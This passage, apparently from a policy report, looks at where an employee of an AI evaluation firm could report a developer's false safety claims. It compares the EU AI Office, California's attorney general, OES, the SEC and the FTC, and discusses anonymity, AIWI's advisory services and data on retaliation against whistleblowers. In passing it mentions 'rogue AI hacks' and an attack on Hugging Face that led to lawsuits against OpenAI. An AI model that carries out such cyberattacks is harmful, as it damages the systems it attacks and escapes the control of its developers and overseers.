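Markopolos warned the SEC about Madoff several times from 2000 onward, but the fraud continued until it collapsed in 2008. The SEC's inspector general later found that inexperienced staff had mishandled detailed complaints. A general enforcement agency could find an AI model's failure on a biological weapons test at least as hard to assess.

The EU AI Office is the best equipped of the new recipients. The European Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, including technology specialists and an AI safety unit. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI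 Office's first requests for information*.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including their test results. Until it does, an evaluator's employee may be one of the few people who can tell the AI Office that a developer's answer is wrong.

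California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has shown that he will use his powers. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he filed a suit alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

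Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered the attack, but the attorney general still sued over OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. A tester with evidence of a false safety statement would be reporting it to an office that already treats misleading the public about AI safety as grounds for a lawsuit.

OES has less power over developers but may hold useful information. Its portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as confidential, also receives large developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, so staff could compare a tester's account with the developer's. *Trust but Verify*, the report on implementing SB 53 by Ziosi and others, has a co-author who now works at OES. The office therefore has at least one person who has studied the law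 closely, but that doesn't mean it can judge a biology test.

| Recipient | Main expertise | Power over a developer | Reporter's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI models | Demand information, evaluate models, impose fines | Can stay anonymous |
| California attorney general | Law enforcement | Investigate, subpoena, sue | Confidential during the initial review |
| OES | Emergencies and cybersecurity | Review and forward reports | Confidential portal |
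| SEC | Securities | Investigate and penalize securities violations | Can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer |
| FTC | Consumer fraud and competition | Investigate and sue over deceptive practices | Can stay anonymous, but gets no protection from retaliation under the laws the FTC enforces |

A good report can also be missed when an office receives too many. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees review them. GAO reports that two individuals sent more than 14,000 tips that year. An office that deals only with AI would receive fewer tips, but might need longer to understand each one.

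None of these offices can guarantee secrecy. SEC and FTC officials told GAO that legal proceedings may reveal who made a report. The Labor Department's OSHA cannot accept anonymous retaliation complaints, because it has to investigate what happened to a particular worker. Anonymity can also weaken a later retaliation claim, because an employer that did not know who made the report can deny having punished anyone for it. A researcher who wants secrecy but may later need to claim retaliation could report confidentially through a lawyer and keep dated records.

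### Private advice

Ganz and Koch describe three services that AIWI runs for people who are unsure what to do. Third Opinion lets someone put questions to independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The person and AIWI choose the experts together. The Contact Hub lists lawyers who take AI cases, some for free, and Defense Grants offer financial support. Free legal help matters because GAO's interviewees named the cost of a lawyer as a deterrent.

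AIWI describes these as services for "insiders" at the frontier of AI and does not say whether an evaluator's employee counts. It campaigns for laws that protect evaluators' staff, so it probably would not turn one away, but the researcher should ask before describing a concern. The freelance tester has a stronger claim to be an insider but should also ask first. A government scientist should be even more careful, because official secrets or trade secrets law may forbid telling a private group anything about a test.

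Third Opinion suits an evaluator's staff less well than a developer's. An evaluator's staff already have technical expertise and may need legal advice more. Their field is also so small that an expert might recognize the test from the question, or work for a competing evaluator. The US trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to technical experts, so a researcher who needs to discuss the evidence itself should start with a lawyer.

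Private support groups can face legal threats too. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. He declined to name the company.

According to AIWI, the EU AI Office also advises people on how to report and whether its tool is the right place to do so. Unlike a lawyer, the Office has no duty to act in the whistleblower's interests.

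### Retaliation where the law forbids it

Laws against retaliation have not ended it. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82 percent of the fraud cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their responsibilities changed significantly. Most of those frauds came to light before or soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, so the figure is weak evidence about newer laws. The retaliation rate in the 30-case study has a similar limitation, because its earliest case dates from 1978.

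More recent figures suggest that official findings against employers are rare. In fiscal year 2023, OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that an employer had retaliated in only 23 cases, while workers settled another 868, according to GAO. A settlement may bring a worker money sooner than a trial would, but it usually leaves no public finding to warn other employers. The totals do not show how many complaints failed.

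Between 2011 and November 2024, the SEC brought five cases over retaliation and 32 over attempts to impede reports. It can penalize a company but cannot give workers their jobs back, so they have to sue for that.

Even agencies with a whistleblower protection office can lose track of the people they are meant to protect. In a separate review, GAO recommended changes at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has such an office. The department agreed to start recording the help it gives whistleblowers before a retaliation investigation ends. In March 2026, a new directive that would let the office track all such corrective actions was still waiting for approval from the department's leaders.

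The official counts probably understate the problem for evaluators, because OSHA's figures record only complaints by workers about employers. If a developer stopped sharing its models with a nonprofit after a researcher's report, and the nonprofit then moved the researcher to other work, the figures would not include the loss of access, and they would include the transfer only if the researcher complained.
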